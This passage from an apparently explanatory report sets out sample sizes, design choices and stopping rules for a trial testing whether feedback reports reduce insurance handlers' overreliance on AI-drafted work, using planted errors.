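An arm is one group in the trial, p₁ is the overreliance rate without feedback, and p₂ is the rate with it. The 7.85 corresponds to 80% power and a 5% significance level. The design effect is needed because 20 decisions by one person provide less information than 20 decisions by different people.

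Suppose each overseer sees 20 known errors and the insurer wants to detect a fall from 40% to 30%:

1. Overseers' true rates have a standard deviation of 10 points, or a variance of 0.01. The total variance of a single decision is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The share due to differences between overseers is 0.01 ÷ 0.24, or about 0.042.
2. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.042, or about 1.79.
3. If every decision came from a different person, each arm would need 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.21) ÷ 0.01, or about 353 decisions.
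4. Multiplying by 1.79 gives about 633 decisions. At 20 per overseer, that is about 32 overseers.

The next table repeats this for the mean improvement of 6.2 points and the median of 2.7 points in Ivers's review of feedback to clinicians. It also shows how the numbers fall if the insurer collects more errors per overseer or adjusts for each overseer's rate before the trial. The adjusted figures use another formula from Rutterford and colleagues and assume that overseers' true rates would otherwise stay the same.

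| Fall to detect | 20 errors each | 20 errors each, adjusted for 20 earlier ones | 100 errors each | 100 errors each, adjusted for 100 earlier ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 32 per arm | 25 | 18 | 6 |
| 6.2 points | 85 per arm | 66 | 49 | 16 |
| 2.7 points | 457 per arm | 358 | 261 | 89 |

Adjusting for a rate based on 20 earlier errors helps only a little because that rate is so noisy. Adjustment helps much more when the earlier figures are reliable. In the Medicare opioid trial, for example, adjusting for earlier prescribing narrowed the confidence interval from about 90 prescriptions wide to about 20.

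These figures are for comparing two arms. The three-arm trial would need about 255 handlers to detect a 6.2-point difference between any two arms. Showing handlers their peers' figures as well as their own, rather than their own alone, probably makes a smaller difference than that, so detecting it would take more handlers.

Randomizing teams also increases the number of handlers needed. If 5% of the variation in handlers' measured rates came from differences between teams, a trial with teams of ten would need about 123 handlers (13 teams) per arm instead of 85. A wider spread between individuals would also increase the number. If true rates had a standard deviation of 15 points instead of 10, the 85 would become about 132.

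### Organisations with few overseers

An insurer with 30 handlers could put 15 in each of two arms. With 20 errors per handler, the trial would have 80% power only if overreliance fell by about 14 points, from 40% to 26%. That is much more than feedback usually achieves, so a non-significant result from a trial this small would not show that the scheme had failed.

The insurer could detect a much smaller fall, of about 6.5 points, with 100 planted errors per handler before the reports begin and 100 afterwards. But each handler reviews 600 drafts a quarter, so even if the insurer planted an error in one draft in 25, reaching 200 errors per handler would take about two years. The insurer would probably replace the AI in that time.

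The formula also slightly underestimates how many groups a small trial needs. Rutterford and colleagues describe a simple correction of adding one group to each arm, which here means one more handler per arm. They advise against trials with very few groups, partly because chance can easily make the arms different from the start.

Small organisations sometimes use a crossover trial, in which everyone spends time in both arms, because it needs fewer participants. This is a poor choice for testing feedback, because people may keep their new habits after the reports stop. A stepped introduction is more suitable, since nobody has to stop receiving reports, but it doesn't make up for having only thirty people.

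Ideally, several organisations would run the same trial together. Six insurers with 30 handlers each could put 90 handlers in each of two arms, enough to detect a 6.2-point fall if they used comparable errors and randomised handlers within each company. An insurer that can't find partners could still use reports to help individual handlers find their mistakes. It should keep the reports cheap and avoid telling regulators that its own before-and-after figures prove the reports work.

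### When to stop

The insurer should write its stopping rules before the first report goes out, because managers who have paid for a scheme may be reluctant to end it. It could use rules like these:

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| A planted error affects a real customer | Stop planting errors until the insurer has corrected the harm and fixed the safeguard |
| Under-reliance rises enough to cancel the benefit | Stop the reports |
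| Job satisfaction falls clearly with peer comparison but not with own figures | Remove the comparison |
| The confidence interval rules out a worthwhile benefit | End the scheme |
| The interval includes both no benefit and a worthwhile one | Extend the trial or find partners, but don't expand the scheme |

A benefit is worthwhile if it justifies the cost of planting errors, checking them and preparing reports. If the insurer decides that this requires a fall of at least 3 points, an estimated fall of 1 point with an interval from −1 to 3 would be a reason to stop. An estimated fall of 3 points with an interval from −4 to 10 would be too imprecise to show whether the benefit is worthwhile.

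Emory's safety results show why it helps to agree on the rules early. Among patients with pneumonia or a urinary tract infection, 1.6% died in hospital before the reports began and 1.7% afterwards. After adjustment, however, the odds of death were 69% higher with the reports, with a confidence interval from no difference to 185% higher. Witt and colleagues treat this as no significant difference. Without an agreed rule, people could have cited the unadjusted rates to justify continuing the reports or the adjusted odds to justify stopping them.

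The insurer shouldn't end the trial early just because the reports seem to be working. If the reports had no effect and the insurer tested the results ten times as the data came in, it would have about a 19% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference. It should wait for the planned end of the trial or use a stricter threshold for early checks. It can stop for harm on weaker evidence, since continuing a harmful scheme is usually worse than delaying a useful one.

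A successful trial doesn't justify sending reports forever. A large insurer could withhold them from a small, randomly chosen group of handlers and check once a year whether the other handlers still catch more errors. It should also run a new test when it replaces the AI, because handlers may be worse at spotting the new system's mistakes.
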